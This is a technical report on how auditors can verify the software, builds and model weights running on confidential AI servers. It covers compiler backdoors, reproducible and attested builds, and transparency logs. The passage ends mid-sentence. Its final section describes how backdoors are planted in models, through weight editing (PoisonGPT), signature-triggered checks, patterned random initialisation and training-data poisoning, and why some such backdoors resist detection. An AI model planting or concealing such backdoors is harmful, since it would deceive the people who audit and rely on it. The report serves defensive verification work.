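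T can contain backdoors, as long as none of them affects this particular compilation in the same way as a backdoor in A would. An attacker would therefore need to have compromised both compilers with this test in mind. Wheeler suggests making that harder by choosing a T that is much older than A, or by running the test on a different type of processor and operating system.

The test can be awkward in practice. When Wheeler demonstrated it on tcc, a small C compiler, with the common compiler gcc as T, gcc could not compile an old version of tcc until he removed some optional performance hints from the source. The test also requires the suspect compiler to give the same output every time and T to support any unusual language features S uses.

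A match shows only that this binary corresponds to this source. The source could still contain a backdoor in plain sight, and another copy of the compiler could differ. Wheeler warns of a "pop-up" attack, in which someone adds malicious code to one version of the compiler's source and removes it from the next. A compiler built with the bad version can continue the attack after the source is clean. The auditor therefore has to review every version in between, or ideally repeat the test at each release.

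Testing the compiler alone wouldn't catch an infected copy of `strip`, the tool that removes symbols from compiled programs. Wheeler proposes extending the test to every tool involved, or even the whole operating system, and rebuilding all of it in a separate environment. This is possible in principle but takes a lot of work, so Wheeler suggests that a few widely trusted organisations do it and publish the hashes.

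### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach is to shrink the bootstrap seed until a person can check it by hand. *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, from another Linux distribution, Guix, describes a collection of more than 22,000 packages built up from a 357-byte program. The program reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the matching bytes. Its own source lists its 357 bytes in that form, with comments explaining them. Guix's developers argue in its manual that the binary can count as source code because the two correspond so directly.

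The seed program builds a slightly more capable one, and several such steps produce a simple compiler. That compiler builds Mes, a better compiler, which leads to a version of tcc, then a 1990s version of gcc, and eventually a modern gcc. The seed includes no prebuilt compiler or strip utility for an attacker to alter.

Some large binaries remained outside the chain when Guix announced it. A ready-made program of about 25 MiB, roughly 70,000 times the size of the seed, still controlled the first builds. The build also ran on an existing Linux kernel, and the chain worked only on Intel-compatible processors. Maintaining such a chain is hard because modern tools depend on each other. Since 2013, for example, compiling gcc has required a C++ compiler, and since 2018 building the standard C library has required Python.

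Bootstrapping also doesn't remove the need to trust the processor that runs the first 357 bytes. Thompson thought a well-made backdoor in microcode would be "almost impossible to detect". An auditor could reduce this risk by repeating the bootstrap on processors from different makers and comparing the resulting files, since backdoors in different processors would be unlikely to alter the files in the same way.

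Auditors can use an existing build chain instead of assembling their own. Distrust, a security firm, started StageX, a set of build tools that people can bootstrap from source and reproduce bit for bit. An auditor who uses StageX relies on a published chain that others can repeat, but someone still has to repeat it to check the result.

### Three routes from source to binary

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to gain assurance about a binary:

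| Route | What the auditor does | What the auditor still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Compiles the reviewed source and checks that the result is identical to the published binary | The compiler and other build tools |
| Binary analysis | Uses tools such as BinDiff to examine whether the published binary matches the source | The tools, and the skill of whoever uses them |
| Pre-checked binary | Accepts a binary that a third party or open-source community has built and checked | The people who did the checking |

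A reproducible build gives auditors the clearest check, because two files are either identical or not. It also doesn't matter who builds the version that goes on the server, since the auditor needs their own copy only for the comparison. But every stage has to be reproducible. If the owner compiles a program, packs it into a container and then turns the container into a server image, a stray timestamp at any stage changes the final hash.

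Binary analysis doesn't require a reproducible build, so it appeals to projects that never planned for one. It can work well when the binaries differ only by a date in a known place. When there are thousands of differences, the auditor has to show that none of them matters, which Wheeler considers extremely difficult if someone may be trying to deceive the auditor. A backdoor can be a few changed instructions among many that changed for harmless reasons.

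Using a pre-checked binary saves auditors the most work, but they must then trust the organisation that checked it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that assurances about such a binary must be legitimate and verifiable, especially when they come from an open-source community. Everyone may assume that someone else has checked. Wheeler quotes a gcc developer's reply to a question about whether anyone was testing for Thompson's attack: "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it."

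An auditor will probably mix these methods. It makes sense to rebuild the owner's code, analyse any small differences that remain, and accept published hashes for common components that several unrelated groups have rebuilt.

### What an auditor can rebuild on a GPU server

How far the auditor can get depends on the layer. This table assumes a Linux server with NVIDIA GPUs:

| Layer | Supplier | Is the source public? | Can the auditor rebuild it? | Who is trusted if not |
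|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest firmware | Cloud provider | On AWS, yes for AMD SEV-SNP machines; on Azure and Google Cloud, closed in 2025 | On those AWS machines | Cloud provider |
| Kernel | Linux developers, through a distributor | Yes | Yes, with the same settings and tools | Distributor |
| Boot settings | Whoever builds the image | Yes, as short text | No compiling needed; the auditor reads and hashes them | Nobody else |
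| Init program, which the kernel starts first | Distributor or cloud provider | Usually | Usually, but a ready-made copy may not match | Whoever compiled it |
| GPU driver | NVIDIA | Only the part that runs in the kernel | In part | NVIDIA |
| GPU libraries | Mostly NVIDIA | Some, but not the main arithmetic libraries | In part | NVIDIA |
| Container | Model owner, largely from third-party packages | Mostly | If the owner fixes every version | Publishers of the packages |
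| Inference engine | Open-source projects, with the owner's changes | Yes, if the owner shares the changes | In principle, but its GPU code needs NVIDIA's compiler | Whoever compiled it, and NVIDIA |
| Microcode | AMD or Intel | No | No | AMD or Intel |
| Security-processor firmware | AMD or Intel | Largely closed | No | AMD or Intel |

The layers between the open-source inference engine and the GPU are the weakest for the auditor. NVIDIA supplies libraries such as cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, as compiled binaries. It also keeps the source of its GPU compiler closed, so nobody outside the company can use diverse double-compiling on it. An auditor can read every line of SGLang's GPU code and still depend on NVIDIA's compiler to translate it faithfully.

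NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says companies in a confidential deployment usually don't need unrestricted access to each other's source. Instead, they agree on signed files, measured builds and rules for releasing keys. When the stakes are higher, especially if code handles customers' data, they may also ask for a source review or evidence of a reproducible build. The auditor in the running example needs that further evidence because a signature shows only who approved a file.

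Trask and colleagues' argument for accepting AMD's and Intel's closed firmware partly applies to NVIDIA's libraries, if the auditor can confirm that the server has the same files every other customer gets. The files could still contain a flaw or a backdoor, but the model owner couldn't have put it there.

### The ready-made parts in Amazon's enclave images

Even when source code is public, the build tools may use someone else's precompiled binary without the user noticing. Trail of Bits found this in Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that customers can create inside a rented Amazon server. The customer supplies a container, and Amazon's tool adds a kernel, an init program and a driver for communicating with the hypervisor. All three come precompiled in a package from Amazon.

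Amazon says these parts come from one of its public source repositories, but Trail of Bits had no way to verify this. The firm compared hashes of the parts from a rented server, a repository where Amazon publishes the binaries, and a fresh build from the source.

| Part | Server and published copy | Fresh build |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Identical | Different, probably because of different settings |
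| Init program | Different | Different from both |
| Driver | Different | Different from both |

The kernel result is fairly reassuring, because the auditor can check the settings separately. The init program and driver are more troubling, because each had three different hashes and an auditor couldn't tell which binary Amazon considered the right one. Trail of Bits found no sign of malice, and ordinary variation between builds could explain the differences. It advised auditors to compile the two programs and investigate any differences, or else accept that they are trusting Amazon's copies.

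Another tool, linuxkit, unpacks the container and packs its files into the image. The copy on the server also differed from the published one, because Amazon was using a slightly modified version. Since linuxkit handles all the customer's files, a malicious copy could alter any of them, much as an infected copy of the strip tool could.

Amazon's command for describing and measuring an image file doesn't read the file in quite the same way as the hypervisor, so someone could craft an image for which the two give different measurements. Trail of Bits advises against using the command on an untrusted image. It recommends building the image from source, or running it and getting the measurements from the hypervisor.

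These findings date from February 2024 and cover one version of the tools, so individual hashes will have changed. Amazon's newer attestable images, which the auditor's GPU server would use, have a different design.

### Rebuilding an Amazon image, from commit to PCR values

Amazon offers two ways to build an attestable Amazon Machine Image (AMI).

The standard way to build the image uses KIWI NG, which assembles it from a written description. The build also writes the reference measurements to a file, according to AWS's *Build the sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description*, but for an auditor this file is only the owner's claim about the image. Most of the software arrives already compiled, because the build installs packages from an Amazon repository, as AWS's *Customize the sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description for your workload* describes. AWS doesn't promise that two such builds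 will be identical.

The other way uses Nix. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Samples* includes a Nix builder for images that are "bit-by-bit reproducible", which is what the auditor needs. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. **Identify the source.** The owner names a commit, which is an exact version of the source code with its own hash. The auditor checks that it is the reviewed version. A lock file in the source fixes the versions of outside components in the same way.
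2. **Read the recipe.** The instructions for building the image decide which programs start and whether anyone can log in. Amazon's standard sample removes every form of interactive access, including remote login and the serial console, and the auditor should check that the owner's recipe does too.
3. **Build the image.** The auditor does this on a computer the owner doesn't control. Nix normally saves time by downloading packages that someone else has compiled, so the auditor should switch that off or accept trusting the download server.
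4. **Find the boot file.** The build produces a read-only disk image and one boot file, which contains the kernel and its start-up options. Those options include the disk image's top hash.
5. **Compute the reference values.** A tool called nitro-tpm-pcr-compute reads the boot file and prints the expected values of PCR4, PCR7 and PCR12.
6. **Question the server.** The auditor sends a nonce. Software on the server uses another tool, nitro-tpm-attest, to request a signed attestation document that includes it.
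7. **Compare.** The auditor checks the signature against a stored copy of Amazon's root certificate, then the nonce, and finally compares PCR4 and PCR12 with the computed values.

The following example shows what would happen if the owner changed one line of the inference program after the review. The four-digit values are invented stand-ins for much longer hashes.

| | Auditor's rebuild | Server with one line changed |
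|---|---|---|
| Inference program | 20f4 | 8ac1 |
| Top hash of the disk image | b7d3 | 15e9 |
| Boot file | 6e08 | c42b |
| PCR4 | 93fa | 07d6 |
| PCR7 | 5c11 | 5c11 |
| PCR12 | 0000 | 0000 |

The changed program gives the disk image a different top hash. The boot file contains that hash, so the boot file changes, and so does PCR4. PCR7 stays the same because the owner signed both versions with the same certificate. PCR12 is zero for both versions because nobody passed extra start-up options to the boot file.

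The auditor must check PCR12, even though its expected value is always zero here. According to Miggo's *GHSA xrv8 2pf5 f3q7*, a copy of a security advisory, nitro-tpm-pcr-compute didn't print PCR12 until version 1.1.0. An auditor who compared only the values that an older version printed could have missed a change to the start-up options. The tool also depends on about two million lines of other software, by Lib.rs's count. Its calculation follows a published standard, so a cautious auditor could check the result with a separately written program.

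If PCR4 doesn't match, the cause may be harmless, such as a different version of a build tool. The owner can send the auditor the server's image, and the auditor can look for the first file that differs. Until someone explains the mismatch, the server is running software that nobody has reviewed.

If the values match, the server started from the image the auditor built, provided that Amazon's hypervisor and firmware reported it correctly. But the auditor may not have compiled everything in that image. When a recipe includes one of NVIDIA's closed libraries, Nix downloads the compiled file, checks its hash and copies it in. The owner and the auditor get identical images, but neither has seen the library's source. The auditor should therefore list every ready-made file that the recipe downloads, including the model weights if they are in the image.

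The guest firmware needs a separate check because Amazon keeps PCR0 constant. On machines with AMD SEV-SNP, which the auditor's GPU server may not support, the processor's launch measurement covers this firmware. AWS publishes the firmware's source and instructions for rebuilding it in Nix with a single command. The auditor then runs the sev-snp-measure tool on the resulting file, specifying the number of virtual processors because the launch measurement also covers their starting state. The output should equal the measurement in AMD's signed report.

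According to deeglaze's *gce-tcb-verifier*, Google signs the reference measurements of its firmware. Customers can use the signatures to check that Google approved the firmware, but they can't rebuild it because its source is closed.

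## How often a rebuild succeeds, and what can stand in for it

For most software that runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), outsiders can't compare a rebuilt image with the one on the server, though the comparison is simple in principle. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 deployments and could reproduce the official measurement for only ten.

The researchers took the deployments from a public list of open-source projects for SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs, and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. They left out abandoned projects and products that customers can't buy directly. To test a deployment, they needed its source code and either a reference measurement or a released binary from which to compute one. Only 27 deployments had both. Another 59 had public source code but no reference, seven had a reference but no public source code, and 22 had neither.

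The researchers could compile 25 of the 27. Seven, including the service that the messaging app Signal uses to find a user's contacts, gave the right measurement from public documentation alone. Three more matched after the developers supplied missing details.

The overall failure rate is therefore 91%, but most of those failures are deployments that nobody outside could test. The auditor in the running example has already seen the source and can ask the owner for a reference measurement, so the 37% success rate among the 27 testable deployments is more relevant. An auditor might do better, because a client has to answer an auditor's questions, whereas many of the developers the researchers contacted never replied.

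### Build tools and the tilt towards SGX

None of the 31 academic projects in the sample was reproducible. Among the other 84, success depended strongly on how the developers built their software:

| Build system | Projects | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto, which can fix the exact version of every input | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| A ready-made Docker container image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
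| A Dockerfile, the recipe for making such an image | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Not specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

A developer interviewed for the study explained that Docker alone isn't enough because a recipe can request a package without naming a version, and the build then downloads whatever version is current that day. Nix requires a hash for each input. The differences in the table are statistically significant, but the highest rate comes from only seven projects, and teams that choose Nix may already care more about reproducibility than other teams.

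SGX accounts for 95 of the 115 deployments. The auditor's GPU server would need a confidential virtual machine using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, and the sample has only 15 SEV-SNP deployments and three TDX deployments. The few AMD results are encouraging, since all four SEV-SNP projects that offered both source and a reference matched without any help. The one testable TDX project matched only in part. Wilde and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the technologies, but with so few cases they were unlikely to find one.

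The four successes suggest that one interviewed developer was too pessimistic about reproducing confidential virtual machines. The developer thought they contain so much software that reproducibility is "virtually impossible to guarantee". However, the successes are weak evidence about a server that also needs NVIDIA's closed GPU libraries.

### Why rebuilds fail

Some of the causes were trivial. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which Azure uses for a tamper-resistant ledger service, compiled without trouble but gave the wrong measurement because the binary depended on the name of the folder in which Microsoft had built it. Once the developers supplied the name, the measurement matched. A compiler option can keep folder names out of a binary. Microsoft has since published full instructions for a newer version that runs on SEV-SNP, and the researchers reproduced that version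 without help.

Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs inside SGX, had incomplete documentation. The documentation named Ubuntu 22.04 as the build platform, but the developers had built the official release on Debian 11, with particular package versions and compiler settings. The researchers' build matched the official release after they copied that environment exactly.

Problems like these are easy to fix if the developers still have the information. The developers of Ternoa, a blockchain project, no longer knew every component that had gone into their release, so nobody can reproduce it. Two other projects wouldn't compile because a component they needed was no longer available.

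Images that contain secrets or certificates must be redesigned before a rebuild can match them. MongoDB-SGX, a protected version of a popular database, generates a new certificate during every build. The measurement covers the certificate, so even the developers can't get the same measurement twice. They could give the server its certificate after it passes attestation, but they chose to generate it during the build because that makes deployment easier.

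Secret Network, the blockchain whose master key the TEE.fail researchers obtained, signs its official SGX program with a key that it keeps private. Outsiders can read the source but have to trust the developers' binary. The project's newer SEV-SNP version is reproducible. In the TDX rebuild, the launch measurement and one of the four additional registers matched. The researchers asked the developers about the other three and got no answer.

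The cause of 11 of the 17 failures is still unknown, and a hash doesn't show which bytes are wrong. When the researchers built MobileCoin, a payment network, at different times and on different file systems, they got the same measurement every time, but it didn't match the official one.

### What the developers said

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX projects. Only one described reproducibility as a priority, and that developer's project blocks a release if the build can't be reproduced. Eight gave reproducibility little or no priority. When asked what "reproducible" meant, seven talked about repeating published results or a program's output, and three described getting the same binary from the same source.

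Making software reproducible doesn't seem prohibitively expensive. One developer's team assigned an employee to it for five or six weeks, and another developer estimated the cost at 5–10% of the development budget over the years. Large projects take much longer. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Linux distribution Debian needed 12 years to produce its first fully reproducible image. However, only 6.1% of the packages in Debian's 2017 release and 2.0% in its 2023 release could not be reproduced.

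Demand for reproducible builds is weak. The developer who treats reproducibility as a selling point said that customers find it important until they learn what checking involves, and then settle for "a checkbox". Another developer pointed out that if the source of an urgent security fix is published immediately so that others can rebuild it, attackers can study the flaw before everyone has updated.

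Twelve volunteers, half of them academics, can't represent a whole industry. But the 59 deployments with public source and no reference measurement support the same conclusion, since publishing a hash takes almost no effort.

### Compiling inside a TEE

If a build can't be made reproducible, the owner can compile the software inside a TEE, which then signs a statement linking the source to the binary. Hugenroth and colleagues' version of this *attested build* works as follows:

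1. A protected machine starts from a public build image.
2. A small supervising program on the machine opens a sandbox, a closed-off area for running untrusted code, and downloads the source into it.
3. The supervisor records the hash of the source. It accepts only one such hash, before any of the project's code runs.
4. The build runs in the sandbox.
5. The supervisor receives the hash of the finished binary and requests a signed report that covers the build image, the source and the binary.

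The sandbox is necessary because a build can run any code its authors choose. Without it, a dishonest owner could submit altered source with a build script that takes over the machine and replaces the recorded hash with that of the reviewed source.

This approach tolerates timestamps and random identifiers, because nobody has to produce the same file twice. Hugenroth and colleagues used it to build five packages that Debian still couldn't reproduce, the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, without changing any source code. Starting the protected machine took about 42 seconds. The builds took 14% longer than on an unprotected machine, or 62% longer with a stronger sandbox. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so a verifier has to trust Amazon's signature.

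*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes an attested build system from the company Confidential.ai that relies on AMD's or Intel's signature instead. The system lists the source commit, dependencies, build tools and output hashes in a single document, and puts the document's hash in the processor's attestation report, next to a nonce. The auditor checks the report, then the document against the report, then the binary against the document.

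The auditor also needs to know the measurement of a genuine Kettle machine. Kettle's own image is reproducible, so the auditor can rebuild it once per release and then check any number of other programs without compiling them. An owner with secret source code can check the build machine the same way before sending it anything.

As of April 2026, Kettle had no inner sandbox, though Arko and Asad planned to add one. This is a serious gap for an auditor who distrusts the owner, because the owner could presumably use a malicious build script as described above. Reading the reviewed scripts wouldn't help, since the owner would submit different ones.

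An attested build also requires trusting the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the build machine. An attacker who can forge attestation reports can also forge evidence of a build. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that users can reject any binary built on firmware later found to be vulnerable. Rejecting those binaries helps when an update can fix the flaw, but not when an attacker has stolen an Intel key. The attestation report also identifies the compiler used, but doesn't show that it was free of a backdoor like Thompson's.

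Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same build on protected machines from several chip makers, to reduce reliance on any one of them. If the results are identical, a user needs to trust only one of the makers, without having to decide which. The results will be identical only if the build is reproducible, so this method strengthens a reproducible build rather than replacing it.

Two other proposals deal with narrower problems. *Attestable Audit* (2026) uses an attested build when the owner won't show the source code to the verifier. The verifier receives only hashes of the source and build settings, and the measurement of the result. The build program must still be open and reproducible, or at least have public binaries. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes a mathematical proof that a particular compiler turned a given source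 into a given binary. The verifier would not have to trust a chip maker, but would still have to trust the compiler.

A simpler option for an auditor working alone is to compile the reviewed source and have the owner deploy that binary. No second build has to match it, but everyone else has to trust the auditor's copy.

### Public logs of released versions

Suppose an owner has 10,000 customers and runs the reviewed software for the auditor and all but one customer, who gets a version that copies prompts. The auditor's rebuild matches because the auditor never sees the altered version. The targeted customer's server also produces a valid attestation report, and the customer won't notice anything wrong if the owner supplies the reference value the report is checked against.

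A transparency log makes this much harder. The owner publishes the measurement of every release in a public log that allows only additions. Customers' software sends prompts only to servers whose measurements are in the log, so it will use the altered version only if the owner lists it where everyone can see it.

The log's structure makes changes detectable. Like a read-only disk image, the log uses a tree of hashes, here combined in pairs at each level. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, about 20 hashes for a million entries. Another proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

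A dishonest log operator could still keep two logs and show one only to the victim (a *split-view attack*). Independent witnesses guard against this by tracking the log and confirming that everyone sees the same one. Users therefore must trust that enough witnesses are honest, rather than trusting the owner or the log operator.

A log entry doesn't show what the software does or which source it came from. If the log contains ten versions that users' software still accepts, an auditor has to review all ten. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest adding entries in which auditors vouch for a particular version of the source, along with notices that withdraw versions with known flaws. Users' software could then require an auditor's approval before sending a prompt.

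### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the best-known AI service with such a log. It handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running software in the public log can read it. Apple promised to publish the complete binary image of every production version within 90 days of logging it.

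Researchers can download a release of Apple's Private Cloud Compute software, check it against the log and run it on a Mac. According to *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on the service, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks.

Apple publishes the source of only some components, so outsiders can't rebuild the whole system and have to analyse the binary, which is slower and less certain than reading source. Because Apple has up to 90 days to publish an image, a harmful version could run for weeks before anyone outside the company could examine it. But Apple couldn't erase the log entry afterwards, and researchers would notice if it never published a matching image.

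Apple also tries to prevent anyone from singling out a user. Requests carry no information that identifies the sender, and they pass through another company's relay, which hides the sender's internet address. The device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. An attacker who broke into one server could read some requests but couldn't choose whose. This protects users even against physical attacks on a few servers, which would leave no trace in the log.

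The original system relies heavily on Apple, which designed the processors, wrote the software and certifies each server's keys. An outside observer monitors the checks on new servers, and Apple commissioned an independent SOC 3 audit of its controls over the system that sets up servers. Users have to trust the observer and the auditor to report the results accurately.

In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to rented servers in Google's cloud, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). This arrangement closely resembles the running example. The servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip. For components that could leak users' data, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes attestation with at least two roots of trust from independent companies, so a stolen Intel key alone shouldn't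 be enough to impersonate a genuine server. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware in the service, which should exclude a processor that someone runs at home. Apple promised to publish all the binaries, but said in June that it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

### Does it matter that few people will rebuild?

Almost no users of an AI service will ever compile its software, so two of the developers that Wilde and colleagues interviewed considered reproducibility irrelevant to end users. The researchers reply that a few skilled people can compile it and publish the measurements for everyone else.

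One honest rebuilder may be enough to expose a substitution. If that person's result doesn't match the official measurement, others can repeat the build and confirm the mismatch without having to trust the first person. An owner considering a substitution can't know who will check, so they have to worry about anyone who might.

This works only if everyone uses the same version. Otherwise the rebuilder will honestly vouch for a clean version while a victim uses a different one, as with the one customer in 10,000. A log can assure users that they have the same version as everyone else, but only if their software checks it.

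Honest builds also have to match reliably, or a mismatch is only weak evidence of wrongdoing. When 17 out of 27 testable projects fail to match, a dishonest owner can blame a mismatch on something harmless, such as a folder name. Nearly every Debian package is reproducible, so a mismatch there is unusual enough to investigate.

Someone also has to rebuild every release, and even if they do so quickly, they may find the substitution only after the altered server has copied some prompts. The threat of exposure should deter a company that depends on its reputation, but it will do less to stop an intruder who needs those prompts only once.

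The auditor in the running example can be the honest rebuilder, since checking the software is the auditor's job. Users would still need to know that the servers handling their prompts run the version the auditor rebuilt. Their software could check this before sending each prompt by looking for a log entry signed by the auditor.

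## Model weights: what attestation and audits can establish about them

The auditor can rebuild much of the rented server's software from source, but not a model's weights, because a compiler doesn't produce them. The weights arrive as a finished file, which the auditor can hash like any other. If the owner stores them on the read-only disk image, the image's top hash covers them. Otherwise, measured code can hash the weights as it loads them and put the result in the attestation evidence. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes this method for the inputs and outputs of AI workloads in general.

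A matching hash shows that the server loaded the same bytes the auditor tested. A product name doesn't show this, because a company can change the weights behind a name without telling anyone. Files with different hashes can still behave almost identically. For example, many owners *quantise* a model (round its weights to fewer bits to save memory), which completely changes the file's hash. The same weights can also give different answers if the owner changes the system prompt (standing instructions that go with every conversation) or adds an adapter (a small set of extra weights), so the auditor needs hashes of these too. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) also calls for publishers to declare whether a model's files contain code, because some file formats can run code when opened.

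### Reading and testing the weights

Huynh and Hardouin, in *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*, compare running a model to running an unknown binary. Weights are large tables of numbers, with no variable names or comments to explain what each number is for, so a reviewer can't read them as they would code.

Testing shows only how the model responds to the inputs in the test. Huynh and Hardouin's company made PoisonGPT by editing a model's weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The altered model passed benchmarks, and a benchmark without that question would not detect the change. Someone planting a backdoor can make it even harder to detect by choosing a trigger that nobody would type by accident.

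### The 2022 result on undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some kinds of model no efficient test can find a backdoor, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits. On ordinary applications, the model is as accurate as the bank expected.

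An honest training procedure produces a classifier h, which sorts inputs into two classes, −1 and +1. A dishonest procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a key. For any input x, someone with the key can quickly find a very similar input x′ such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

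Goldwasser and colleagues describe two ways to plant a backdoor. One works on any model, but hides the backdoor only from people who can send the model inputs and see its outputs. The trainer adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the input, and the model misbehaves only when the check passes. Triggering the backdoor without the signing key would require forging a signature. But an auditor with the weights and code might notice the check.

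The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws those random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

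The proof rules out an efficient backdoor detector that works on every kind of model, since that detector would have to work on these simple models, which have a single hidden layer. It doesn't show that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a large language model.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in one of the 2022 constructions the key is of little use, because anyone can find equally effective misleading inputs without it. The paper's own construction works in deeper networks, and its key lets the trainer find pairs of different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. Honestly trained models of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest trainer picks the random numbers in a way that reveals one pair. Even a detector with unlimited computing power could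 do little better than guess whether a model has the backdoor, because the two kinds of model have almost the same distribution of weights.

This construction, too, requires the first layer to stay random throughout training, the later layers not to greatly magnify or shrink differences, and the inputs to be whole numbers within a fixed range. Large language models don't normally meet all three requirements.

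*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to models in ordinary use. It proves, for pre-trained image classifiers, that a detector can't distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. An auditor who already has the original's hash would still notice that the weights had changed, so the result matters more when the auditor first receives the model from the party under suspicion.

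Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 backdoor construction for language models that relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) helps explain why obfuscation matters. It shows that when an attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, no efficient defence is possible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation.

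The most encouraging result concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a backdoor by adding examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker can't give this kind of backdoor cryptographic protection if the secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of those examples. The backdoor works only if training can learn the rule from the examples, and in that case a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it in the same way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

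The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. It therefore helps more against an outsider who slips examples into the owner's data than against a dishonest owner, who controls the whole process.

Several researchers suggest neutralising backdoors without finding them, an approach that *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) also studies. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input, which works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. They also show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. In any case, further training produces new weights with a new hash, so the auditor would have to repeat any tests.

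### Training as a build

If auditors can't establish what finished weights will do, they could check how the owner made them. Training data and code then correspond to source code, and training corresponds to compiling. To repeat a training run exactly, an auditor would need the items below, most of which also appear in Tan and colleagues' list of what a training record should identify.

| What the auditor needs | Why it matters |
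|---|---|
| The exact data, in order | A few extra examples may be enough to plant a backdoor |
| Training code and settings | They determine how each example changes the weights |
| Versions of all the software | Another version may do the same arithmetic in a different order |
| Random seeds | They set the starting weights and shuffle the data |
| Type and number of chips | They affect rounding, and often the order of the data |
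| Enough money to repeat the run | One estimate for Llama 65B, an older model, was $5 million |

Even with all of this, the weights usually come out different, because of the same rounding effects that make a model's answers hard to reproduce. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

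These errors are tiny, but each training step builds on the last. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in these errors produce meaningfully different models. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that the owner lied. Huynh and Hardouin complain that even an honest developer can't prove which data went into a model, and that nobody can disprove a dishonest developer's claim to have used a respectable dataset.

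Engineers have started to make training repeatable. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) cites an October 2026 NVIDIA article on doing the same with NVIDIA's software. But deterministic training guarantees the same result only on the same kind of machine, so an auditor may have to rent the same kind of hardware as the owner's.

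Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model whose training steps anyone can reproduce exactly on different hardware. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every chip, computes each random number from the seed and a position, and keeps the data in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs. Their company, Gensyn, released the data, the code, a hash for each step and a copy of the weights every 100 steps. An auditor can replay one step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit.

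The model has only 1.6 billion parameters, but training it took 48 H100 GPUs 29.5 days, and the reproducible software cost about five times as much to run as ordinary optimised software. Repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to check different steps. The auditors together have to check nearly every step, because if they check a random 90%, an owner who cheated in a single step still has a 10% chance of going undetected.

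A successful replay shows that the weights came from the published data and code, but somebody still has to check that data for problems, and it contains hundreds of billions of tokens. Donaghy and colleagues also call their library of reproducible operations proprietary, so auditors who can't read its source have to trust it, just as they would a closed-source compiler.

Repeating a run exactly would also reproduce a backdoor hidden in the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent such a backdoor. The auditor can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they are properly random, or several independent servers can generate them together. Computing the numbers from a seed by a fixed public rule, as OPEN-1B does, should leave an owner little room to hide a pattern.

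### Attested records of training

Instead of repeating the training, the auditor could rely on evidence that someone recorded at the time. AICert, a tool from Mithril Security, uses a TPM for this. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, it works as follows:

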